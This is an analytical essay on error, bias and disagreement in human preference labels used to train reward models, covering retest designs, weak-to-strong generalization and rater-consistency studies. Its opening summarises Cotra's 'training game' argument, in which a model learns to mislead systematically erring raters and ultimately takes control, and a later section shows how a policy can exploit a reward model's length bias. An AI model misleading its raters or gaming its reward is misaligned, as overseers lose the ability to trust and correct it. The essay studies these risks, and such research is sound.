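1. A company trains a model on many difficult tasks by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the model becomes a capable planner with a broad understanding of the world.
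2. The model's understanding extends to its own training and to the psychology of the people who judge it.
3. Those people make systematic errors, so in some situations a response that misleads them earns more reward than an honest one.
4. Training pushes the model towards behaviour that maximises its expected reward.

If all four are true, training favours a model that works out what raters will reward over a model that pursues the goal they had in mind. Cotra calls the first strategy playing "the training game". Both strategies earn the same reward when raters judge correctly, but the first earns more when raters err predictably. Cotra says her scenario is highly simplified and takeover is not certain, and she assumes the company takes only basic safety measures. The later steps, from misleading raters to seizing control, depend on further claims about what happens once the model acts in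 the world.

We can work out how large the advantage in the third premise would be if the task were simply to predict labels. Imagine one model that always outputs the target judgement and another that always outputs the label raters are more likely to give. On pair x, a fresh label matches the first model with probability 1 − e(x) and the second with probability e(x) or 1 − e(x), whichever is larger. The second model's advantage is therefore

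accuracy gap = average of max(2e(x) − 1, 0)

The two models give the same answer on pairs where e(x) is below one half, so the gap there is zero. If e(x) is 0.6 on a quarter of the pairs and below one half on the rest, the overall gap is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 percentage points. The three invented datasets give the following results.

| | Scattered | Mixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target judgement matches a fresh label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
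| Best prediction of the raters matches it | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Accuracy gap | 0 points | 10 points | 25 points |

In the scattered dataset, a model matches the raters' labels most often by always predicting the correct label, and this holds at any uniform error rate below 50%. In the fixed dataset, a model that predicts the correct labels is a quarter less accurate at matching the raters than one that reproduces their mistakes.

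Predictable errors don't always produce a gap. The tired rater described earlier mislabels 10% of pairs in the morning and 40% in the evening. Even a model given the time of each label would match her labels most often by giving the correct answer, since most of her labels are right at both times.

### Can a model learn the mistakes?

The accuracy gap is an upper limit because it assumes the model has access to e(x) for every pair. One objection to Cotra's argument is that a real model may be unable to predict which judgements raters will get wrong. If the mislabelled quarter of the fixed dataset were an arbitrary selection with no common feature, a model could at best memorise those pairs and could not predict errors on new ones.

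*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested how much this matters, using tasks with known answers instead of preference pairs. In each experiment, a weak supervisor labelled the data and a stronger student learned from the labels. The first experiment used science questions that a language model had converted into lists of numerical features. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used only some of the features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce every decision the supervisor made.

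The student learned the supervisor's errors and ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers started with correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisor's error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to one supervisor's labels, and a student trained on the result came close to that supervisor's original accuracy. Training had therefore averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

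The random flips in this experiment also show how training can differ from a repeated-labelling test. Each flipped item had a permanently wrong label, so rereading the same record would give the same error. But nothing in the item indicated that its label was wrong, so the student could average the errors away. An error's effect on training depends on whether the model can predict the error from the text, whatever caused the rater to make it.

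A second set of experiments used full language models and held the error rate constant while changing which labels were wrong. The flipped labels were on random items, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or items chosen by a strong model's confidence. The students' accuracy varied widely across conditions. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. With errors on the longest prompts, the students quickly began to copy the mistakes. With errors from a real weak model, they often improved first and copied the mistakes later.

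The researchers also made imitation trivial by stating the supervisor's answer in each prompt. The new student closed 0.002 of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels, down from about 0.2 without the added answer.

Some evidence also supports the objection. Without the added sentence, the strongest students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did. The researchers warn that this pattern may not hold for superhuman models, which could be very good at imitating people. The supervisors were also smaller language models rather than people, and human errors may be easier or harder to predict from the text.

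Training only on easy items, where raters make fewer errors, avoids the labels most likely to be wrong, but it also leaves the model without guidance on the items that are hardest to judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested this approach on chess puzzles with correct labels and known difficulty ratings. Models trained on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300, often improved on somewhat harder puzzles, up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse.

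### How a bias pays when most labels are right

During training, a language model writes new responses and the reward model scores them. The language model can therefore exploit a bias even when e(x) is below one half on every pair and the accuracy gap is zero.

Take the tired rater's error rates, 10% and 40%, and suppose they depend on length instead of the time of day. In every pair, one response is better by the same amount and one is 100 words longer. Raters mislabel 10% of pairs when the better response is the longer one and 40% when it is the shorter one. If both cases are equally common, 25% of all labels are wrong. A Bradley-Terry reward model that adds separate points for quality and length will fit

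quality + length = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

quality − length = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The solution is 1.30 points for better quality and 0.90 points for an extra 100 words. The reward model ranks every pair in the dataset correctly, since 1.30 is more than 0.90. But a language model that learns to pad its answers by 100 words gains 0.90 points without improving them. If the reward model gives the same bonus for the next 100 words, an answer that is 200 words longer and one step worse gains 1.79 points and loses 1.30, so it scores higher than the better answer. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the padding but doesn't remove the incentive.

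With the original tired rater, the fit would give 1.10 points for quality and none for length. The time of day isn't an input to the reward model, so her errors are equivalent to a uniform error rate of 25%. The two datasets have identical error rates in each half, but only one contains an error that the language model can exploit by changing how it writes.

Random label errors can also lead to exploitable mistakes when data are limited. A reward model trained on too few labels will overrate some responses and underrate others by chance, and searching for the highest score tends to find the overrated ones. Suppose 16 responses are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The top-scoring response will be overrated by about 0.88 on average, almost as much as the 0.90 bonus for 100 extra words. Four times as many labels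 would roughly halve this error, but the length bonus would stay the same however many labels the same raters gave.

Large errors do occur in practice. Afsharrad and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on HelpSteer2 without adding noise. It misranked 433 pairs on RewardBench, by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. They did not determine how many of these errors came from random label mistakes, biases or the model's own limits.

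A uniform correction such as robust DPO doesn't remove a length bias. In the example above, setting ε to the true average flip rate of 25% would make matters worse. If every label flipped at that rate, no response would win more than 75% of its labels, but responses that are both better and longer win 90%. The corrected loss keeps falling as the score difference on those pairs grows, so no finite scores minimize it.

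Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* show a related failure. The researchers generated preferences from a formula that gave each feature of a response a weight, then flipped labels either at random or according to a feature that had nothing to do with the true preference. They measured the angle between the true weights and the fitted ones. The angle is zero if the fit gets the relative importance of the features right, whatever the overall size of the scores. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the results were:

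| | Correct labels | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9° | 22° | 22° |
| Flips that depend on a feature | 9° | 34° | 34° |

Robust DPO brought the overall size of the scores closer to the truth but left the angle unchanged in both cases. More data would reduce the angle when flips are random, but when flips depend on a feature, the fit can settle on the wrong weights.

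Xu and colleagues therefore replace the single ε with a flip probability that varies from pair to pair, and they estimate it from features such as length. According to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, this approach is guaranteed to find the right answer, given enough data, only if its model of the flip probability is correct. The developer has to know in advance which features the errors depend on.

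## Repeated labelling and the size of random noise

A developer can measure how much labels scatter without knowing a single correct answer, by collecting more than one label on the same pair. Suppose raters choose the first response on some pair with probability p. Two independent labels disagree if one picks the first response and the other picks the second, which can happen in two ways:

P(disagree) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

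If each rater independently chooses the first response with probability p, two labels disagree most often when p is 0.5, at half the time. They disagree 32% of the time whether p is 0.8 or 0.2. But if the first response is really better, the error probability is 20% when p is 0.8 and 80% when p is 0.2, so the disagreement rate alone doesn't determine the error rate. With enough repeats, the developer can learn which response raters usually choose, but checking whether that choice is right takes experts or known answers.

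The formula also assumes that the labels are independent. A rater who remembers her earlier answer and repeats it will look more consistent than she is. So will a rater who always clicks the response on the left, if the responses stay in the same order.

### Same rater, different raters, or both

In a retest, the same rater labels the same pair again later. Her stable leanings affect both labels in the same way, so they don't produce disagreement. Disagreement comes from the scatter in her own choices and any change in conditions, such as tiredness. This is the occasion noise described earlier.

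In a panel, several people label the same pair once each. Their disagreement combines random variation in each person's labels with stable differences between people, and one round of labels can't separate the two. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a panel to measure how similar people find two chatbot responses. Eight annotators divided up 90 pairs of responses so that three people labelled each pair. The annotators later returned to the same pairs but answered different questions, so the second round wasn't a retest.

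A crossed design combines the two, with several raters who each label the same pairs at least twice. Let p now vary from rater to rater. For any pair, averaging over randomly chosen raters gives

disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters = 2 × (variance of p across raters)

Suppose raters disagree with one another on 40% of pairs, and with themselves on 32% when they label the same pairs again. Random noise accounts for 32 of the 40 points, and stable differences in taste between raters account for the other 8. Without the repeated labels, the 40 points could be all noise or all differences in taste.

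| Design | What produces disagreement | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Retest | Occasion noise | Stable differences between raters; shared bias |
| Panel | Occasion noise and stable differences, mixed together | The size of each part; shared bias |
| Crossed | Occasion noise and stable differences, measured separately | Shared bias |

The crossed design can also split the stable differences into level noise and stable pattern noise. Level noise appears as a gap between raters' averages over all pairs, and stable pattern noise is the rest.

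Having every rater label every pair is expensive, but a developer can have each rater label a small sample twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their cost estimate, five people label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label, and 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to flag someone who guesses throughout, but not to rank ordinary raters, because with 20 repeats a retest agreement of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

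### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a retest of human preference labels. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own chatbot history. The chatbot had written one answer with access to stored facts about the participant and the other without. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the comparisons again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%).

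If each participant had a fixed preference on every pair, and every label had the same chance q of differing from it, then 2q(1 − q) = 0.32, which gives q = 20%. The last column below shows the result of the same calculation for each strength of preference.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Retest agreement | Implied chance of departing from a fixed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 29% |
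| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 15% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 20% |

The sample is too small to establish that people repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones, though this is plausible. The difference between the two groups is 15 points, with a standard error of about 11. If all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for overall agreement would run from about 57% to 78%, which corresponds to a q between 13% and 32%. But the comparisons came from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

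Ties may also have lowered the agreement. The scale had a middle option, "about the same", and the researchers counted a repeat as agreement only if it favoured the same response. If, say, 12 of the 24 mismatches were ties and the rest were reversals, agreement without the ties would be 51 out of 63, or 81%, and q would be about 11%.

Some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. One user in the study asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. Three days later, that user might judge the two answers by how the presentation went. The researchers had also selected pairs in which the stored facts substantially changed the answer, so the result may not apply to ordinary chat data.

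### What extra labels on a pair add

The estimate of 20% assumes that every label has the same chance of departing from a fixed preference. Retest agreement would also be 68% if participants had completely settled preferences on 36% of pairs and guessed on the other 64%. Someone who knew all the participants' preferences could predict 80% of new labels in the first case, but at most 68% in the second.

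Two labels per pair can't distinguish these cases, and a third label doesn't help much. The chance that three labels all agree is 1 − 3p(1 − p), which depends on p in the same way as the disagreement between two labels does. It comes to 52% in both cases. Four labels do distinguish them:

| Split of four independent labels | Even scatter | Settled or guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 41% | 44% |
| 3–1 | 44% | 32% |
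| 2–2 | 15% | 24% |

Guessing produces more even splits. With four labels on each of several thousand pairs, a developer could easily detect the difference between 15% and 24%. If the four labels come from four different people, as in MultiPref, an even split can also mean that two people firmly prefer one response and two firmly prefer the other.

A third label is still useful for voting, and it gives weak evidence about the individual pair. If participants either have settled preferences or guess, as in the last column, they guessed on about 31% of the pairs where all three labels agree.

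The same reasoning applies to claims about how well a reward model could do. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, "approaching the test-retest consistency of 73.9%". The upper limit on accuracy can be higher than retest agreement, because both labels in a retest are noisy, whereas a model's predictions don't have to be. If random noise affects every preference equally, a perfect model would match 85% of strong preferences. The limit is as low as retest agreement only if every preference is either settled or a pure guess. The limit for this task is therefore between 74% and 85%, before allowing for the small sample, so the model may have more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

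### Published agreement rates

Most published agreement rates compare different people. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers that year. In a 2023 study using MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, human raters agreed 81% of the time, excluding ties. HelpSteer3-Preference reported the weighted kappa of 0.89 mentioned earlier, for filtered labels, in 2025.

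Participants in the 2026 retest agreed with themselves less often (68%) than the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another (73%). Within a single pool of raters and pairs, self-agreement could fall below agreement between raters only through sampling error, because the variance in the crossed-design formula can't be negative. The two rates come from different tasks, response scales and rules for counting ties, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much raters differ.

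### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few public preference datasets have the same rater label the same pair twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead looked for cases where one person had happened to score the same or similar material more than once. They used PRISM's scores for chatbot responses and PluriHarms's scores for how harmful a prompt is, both on scales that run up to 100. They used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, and counted a person's scores for two similar prompts as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

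| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Matches (two scores by one person for similar prompts) | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent matches | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average difference between the two scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

Neither percentage is a rate of random noise. In PRISM, the researchers matched prompts but not responses. Of the 136 inconsistent matches, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses. So in about half of them, the person was scoring two different responses, one of which may have been better. In an appendix, the researchers apply the same similarity threshold to what appears to be a wider pool and find 43,933 matches, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. That rate is nearly the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, as we would expect if most of the inconsistency came from the responses.

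The 673 matches in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. The researchers judged that in four of the pairs, the two prompts differ in how harmful they are. In one such pair, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it holds on its pupils. A careful person should score the prompts in these four pairs differently, and most of the 240 inconsistencies come from them.

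The other three pairs make the same request in different words, and they are more informative:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | People whose scores differ by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

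Large differences are about as common for the app as for the reactor. For the app, they go in both directions and nearly cancel. This could be random noise, or people could have stable but opposite reactions to the wording, and only a retest could distinguish the two. For the reactor, scores average 15 points higher for the first wording. This difference is predictable in new scores, so at least part of the inconsistency is systematic, unless the first wording, which mentions ignoring alarms, actually describes something more dangerous.

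### The 44 exact repeats

To rule out differences in the material, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM matches to 44 in which the prompt, response and chatbot were the same. The two scores in each match differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. They then read each case and sorted it by the probable cause of the difference.

| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
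| Non-attitude | 25 | The person has no real preference but has to give a score | A correct answer about burying a geocache gets 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The person forms a view on the spot, and it depends on what comes to mind | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model gets 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | The person misreads the response or the task | A response that merely repeats the prompt gets 47 and 1 |
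| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | The person has a real view that is still forming | A response that agrees with a political statement gets 63 and 85 |

These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The researchers selected them because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the count excludes exact repeats with similar scores.

The categories are also harder to verify than the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases about opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this as support for their categories, but the pattern partly follows from their definition, because they called a case a non-attitude largely because its content seemed to offer nothing to have a preference about. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference could produce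 the same scores.

A change in score may not affect a preference label. Someone who scores more harshly on Tuesday than on Monday might score both responses 30 points lower and still prefer the same one. PRISM's exact repeats are therefore less informative about pairwise labels than the smaller retest of chatbot users is.

### Is inconsistency biased towards leniency?

Ghafouri and colleagues make the stronger claim that unstable judgements in PluriHarms push the overall verdict towards leniency. They found a correlation of −0.65 between each person's inconsistency and the average harm score that person gave. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

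The result depends on how they measured inconsistency. They grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy and calculated the variance of each person's scores across different prompts within a theme, not across repeated judgements of the same prompt. They then divided this variance by the variance expected in random sets of the same person's scores. A low ratio means that the person gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

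People who give high scores have less room to vary, because the scale stops at 100. Someone whose scores average 50 can have a standard deviation of up to 50 points, but someone whose scores average 90 can't exceed 30. Dividing by each person's own variance corrects for only part of this. Suppose two people score four violent prompts and four harmless ones, and each person always gives the same prompt the same score. Both give the harmless prompts 0. The lenient person gives the violent ones 40, 60, 80 and 100. The strict person scores each violent prompt 30 points higher, up to the limit of 100, which gives 70, 90, 100 and 100.

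| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 35 | 45 |
| Variance within the violent theme | 500 | 150 |
| Variance across all eight prompts | 1,475 | 2,100 |
| Ratio | 0.34 | 0.07 |

The strict person looks almost five times as consistent, although both would score every prompt the same way again. Scores crowded near zero would push the correlation in the other direction, so the size of this effect in PluriHarms depends on how many prompts are near each end of the scale. The Goldman Sachs prompts had an average score of about 6 and few large differences, which suggests that the ends of the scale matter. Retesting prompts with scores near the middle would be a fairer way to check whether lenient people are less consistent.

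Age, education, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. The theme accounted for about half of the remaining variance in the researchers' model, and the person for about 11%. A developer who repeats items to find unreliable raters should therefore spread the repeats over many themes, since a person's consistency on one theme does little to predict their consistency on another.

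Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the less consistent people reverses the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation described in an appendix, they repeatedly drew panels of five people and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11.

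If filtering worked mainly by removing random noise, we would expect the two halves to lean the same way on most prompts. But the more consistent half is also stricter, so the filter partly replaces a mixed panel with a strict one. The reversals show that the choice of raters affects the verdict, but not that the filtered verdict is closer to the target judgement. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

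### Stable averages from unstable labels

Some datasets have a reported reliability close to 1 even though they contain no repeated labels. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. They took 258 conversations and put the same advertisement at the front of the answer, early, late or at the end. Twelve students and researchers compared the versions two at a time, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once with it unmarked. The dataset keeps one label for each comparison and question.

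To test reliability, the researchers split the conversations at random into two halves and used a version of the Bradley-Terry model to score the four positions in each half. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. Because each half has only half the data, they adjusted the correlation ρ with the Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of the full dataset:

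reliability = 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

Over 100 random splits, the reliability for overall preference was 0.975 with the sponsorship mark and 0.966 without it.

These figures describe averages over hundreds of labels. Without the mark, the fitted scores were 0.352 for the late position and 0.132 for the front. Leaving aside ties and presentation order, the late version wins with probability 0.352 / (0.352 + 0.132), or 73%. If this probability were the same in every conversation, two labels on the same comparison would disagree 40% of the time. But each half contains 129 such comparisons, and the late version would win between about 65% and 80% of them in 95% of splits, so both halves would almost always rank it above the front version.

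Split-half reliability can't distinguish labels that never change from a case where two labels disagree 40% of the time, because the averages would be equally stable. If everyone preferred the late version in 73% of the conversations and the front version in the rest, for example, a retest would show perfect agreement. Ai and colleagues caution that split-half reliability doesn't set a ceiling on human performance. Their prediction test covered all six questions they put to raters. The best model matched only 56% of the labels without the sponsorship mark, where the choices were one version, the other or a tie. The low accuracy could come from scatter in the labels or from weaknesses in the model.

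A high correlation is also easier to reach with only four scores, one of which is far below the others. If one half of the data produced the scores above and the other half produced the same scores with the late and end positions swapped, the correlation would still be 0.80, or 0.89 after the adjustment, even though the best position would differ between the halves.

Ai and colleagues split the data by conversation, so the same twelve annotators, with the same leanings, contributed to both halves. Dividing the annotators into two groups would test whether the ranking depends on who gave the labels, although a bias shared by all twelve would still appear in both groups.

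## Disagreement that is neither noise nor bias

Raters sometimes disagree even though each read both responses carefully and would give the same label next week. They may want different things from a chatbot, or take "helpful" to mean different things. Whether any of their labels are errors depends on the target judgement.

### A 40% error rate without a mistake

Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer the long necklace answer and 40% firmly prefer the short one. If an analyst collects one label from each of 1,000 people and uses the majority view as the target, she will count about 400 labels as wrong, an error rate of about 40%. If she uses each rater's own settled preference as the target, the error rate is zero.

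If the analyst instead assumes that everyone prefers the long answer and that accidents flipped 40% of the labels, she will correct for that flip rate and estimate that (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.8), or 100%, of people prefer the long answer, leaving out the minority who don't.

A third explanation is that many people have no preference and pick at random because the form doesn't offer a tie. Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many labels there are. A 60–40 split can arise when 80% of raters see a tie and pick at random, as long as the other 20% all prefer the long answer.

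### Error to remove or information to keep

One argument for treating disagreement as error is that a developer usually trains one chatbot with one default style. Written guidelines can specify what raters should reward, so a rater who ignores them is wrong by that standard, even if she is sincere. Another argument is that keeping every label means keeping the careless ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially on every benchmark when trained on verified labels collected under clear protocols. It also suggests that benchmark pairs tend to have a clear winner, so the gains may be weak evidence about pairs like the necklace example. The paper acknowledges that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal".

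Others argue that a single label discards information about the item. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, call the single correct truth an "antiquated ideal". They propose collecting many people's readings of the same sentence and using the spread to measure the range of reasonable interpretations. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that labels can differ because several answers are plausible. She prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right. A chatbot developer could use the spread of labels to find prompts that need a clarifying question. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that how labels are combined determines which valid interpretations a model can learn from.

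Both sides accept that careless mistakes exist, and Plank separates attention slips from variation. They disagree about whether the pair has a single target judgement. It clearly does when one response offers the wrong algorithm. Aroyo and Welty claim that truth outside mathematics is relative and closely tied to agreement. That is too strong for preference labels, because it would mean that a panel that unanimously trusted an invented medical citation could not be wrong, and shared bias would be impossible by definition. For the necklace question, by contrast, a single target exists only if the developer chooses one.

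*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors but keeps differences in grading, as when one rater calls two responses "good" and "normal" and another calls them "good" and "bad". This rule covers disagreement about how much better a response is, but not disagreement about which response is better, as among the necklace raters.

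### Repeats and a tie option

Statistics can't determine the target, but a developer can check whether raters' differences are stable. The table gives three explanations for the same 60–40 split and the results expected under each, assuming repeated labels are independent.

| | Stable split | Accidental flips | Hidden ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying views | 60% prefer long, 40% short | Everyone prefers long | 20% prefer long, 80% have no preference |
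| Two people disagree | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| One person disagrees with her earlier label | 0% | 48% | 40% |
| Raters who choose "tie" if allowed | 0% | 0% | 80% |

High retest agreement with low agreement between raters indicates that raters have stable but different preferences. Raters also need a tie option, because someone with no preference is about as inconsistent as someone who makes accidental errors. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeats and a tie option together recover the average preference, the stable differences between raters and the share of ties. They tested this on simulated data, with 512 anonymous labels for each pair and up to 64 repeats. MultiPref has only four labels per pair, which is far too few to diagnose a single pair this way.

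Researchers rarely collect the necessary data. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting both agreement between annotators and the consistency of each annotator's repeated labels, but its systematic review of language-processing research found that few papers report that consistency. The retest of chatbot users described earlier can't supply these data, because participants judged answers to their own questions.

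Stability also doesn't establish that a difference is legitimate, because a biased rater can be just as consistent.

### Raters who review their own reasons

A rater's reasons can help separate a considered view from a mistake. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tested this on natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items, sometimes giving an item more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all 1,933 reasons without names attached, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if no one who had given it still accepted their own reason.

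One item pairs a text saying that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the text gives no maximum price. A third said that the statement followed from the text, and a fourth said that it contradicted the text. These last two later rejected their own reasons, which left "neither" as the only valid label. Two colleagues still accepted the reason for "contradiction", so a vote among them would have kept that label even though the annotator who chose it had changed their mind.

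| | Before review | Accepted by the author | Accepted by at least two of three colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1,933 | 1,712 (88.6%) | 1,601 (82.8%) |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance much as kappa does), rose once annotators withdrew their mistakes, but many items still had more than one label that annotators stood by. The items came from sentences that had already divided annotators, so the proportions of errors and remaining disagreements would probably be different in an ordinary dataset.

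Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors in 188 of the 500 items (37.6%). But self-review eliminated only 129 labels, so at most 129 items (25.8%) can contain an error by the definition above. The count of 188 probably includes items where one annotator withdrew a reason but another still supported the same label.

Self-review misses mistakes that people still think are correct, and people may abandon a defensible label after reading their colleagues' reasons. The results also depend on how self-critical each person is. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data with two definitions of error: departing from the consensus label, and rejecting one's own reason. Departures from consensus varied more between items than between annotators, whereas self-rejection varied almost entirely between annotators. However,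 the data covered only four annotators, too few for a precise estimate of how much annotators vary in self-rejection.

The two definitions also pick out different items. On ambiguous items, annotators' odds of departing from consensus were about nine times as high as on other items, but their odds of rejecting their own reason were about a third lower. Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items partly from the annotations themselves, which inflates the first result. The second result suggests that people often stand by their labels on the items where they disagree most.

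Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether software could find the errors. Among the 100 labels that GPT-4 rated most suspicious after reading the reasons, 46 were errors, compared with about 15 expected by chance. At least 43 of the other 54 were valid labels on items with more than one valid label. Deleting all 100 would therefore have removed almost as much legitimate variation as error.

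It is not yet known what this procedure would reveal in preference data, but some of the material it needs already exists. HelpSteer3-Preference's raters wrote short justifications, which a developer could send back to them for review.

### Coded causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in preference data by reading the disputed pairs. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 more from each to check their consistency, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. A pair could have several causes, and the most common included:

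| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors, but their table supports a weaker conclusion. The "errors" row counts mistakes in the responses, which raters may have missed or weighed differently, so it isn't a rate of wrong labels. There is also no category for careless clicks. Most pairs of responses differ in length or format, so a coder can usually find a plausible reason for a disagreement that was an accident. Also coding the pairs on which raters agreed would show whether these differences are more common on disputed pairs.

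The coders also inferred the reasons from the text instead of asking the raters. When one rater chose a 356-word answer over a 53-word one, she may have wanted the detail or assumed that longer answers are better. The first reason is a preference and the second could be a bias, but both would go in the top row.

These disagreements are partly predictable, which is better evidence that they aren't all accidental. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict the spread of raters' opinions as well as the average. Given one pair with strongly opposed preferences and one without, the best model identified the divided pair 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 64.8% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. If accidental errors were equally likely on every pair, no model could predict which pairs would divide raters, although near-ties could also produce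 a pattern like this.

On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner about as often when raters' preferences diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when raters agreed on a preference (73.1%), so a developer who looked only at its verdicts would not know which pairs had divided people.

### Groups with different answers

If the annotators who disagree belong to known groups, a statistical model can estimate a separate answer for each group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer to an item when paying attention, and that each annotator sometimes answers carelessly. The model therefore treats a label as evidence of carelessness if it differs from the group's usual answer, but not if it differs only from the overall majority.

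NUTMEG was tested on 150 simulated annotators, split 80–20 into two groups, with five labels on each of 500 items. Its estimates of how careful each annotator was had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that allows only one correct answer per item. NUTMEG recovered the minority's answers less accurately than the majority's. With five labels drawn at random, about a third of items (0.8⁵) would have no label from the minority.

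The method requires the developer to know which groups matter. If a preference for short answers is unrelated to age, politics and every other recorded trait, the model will treat some sincere labels as careless. The model also assumes that a group's consistent answer is correct for that group, so it can count a shared bias as the correct answer.

### How a reward model combines different preferences

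Most reward models have no input for the rater's identity, so they have to combine everyone's preferences into one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. This includes the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, and random lapses in judgement.

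A Bradley-Terry model fitted to preference labels provably ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response. At the best fit, the model's predicted number of wins for each response equals the actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so responses with more actual wins get higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score.

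For example, suppose the chatbot has a third answer to the necklace question, the single word "Gold". The 60% who want detail rank the long answer first, the short one second and "Gold" last. The 40% who dislike lists rank the short answer first, "Gold" second and the long one last. Every rater always follows her own ranking.

| Response | Beats long | Beats short | Beats "Gold." | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
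| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
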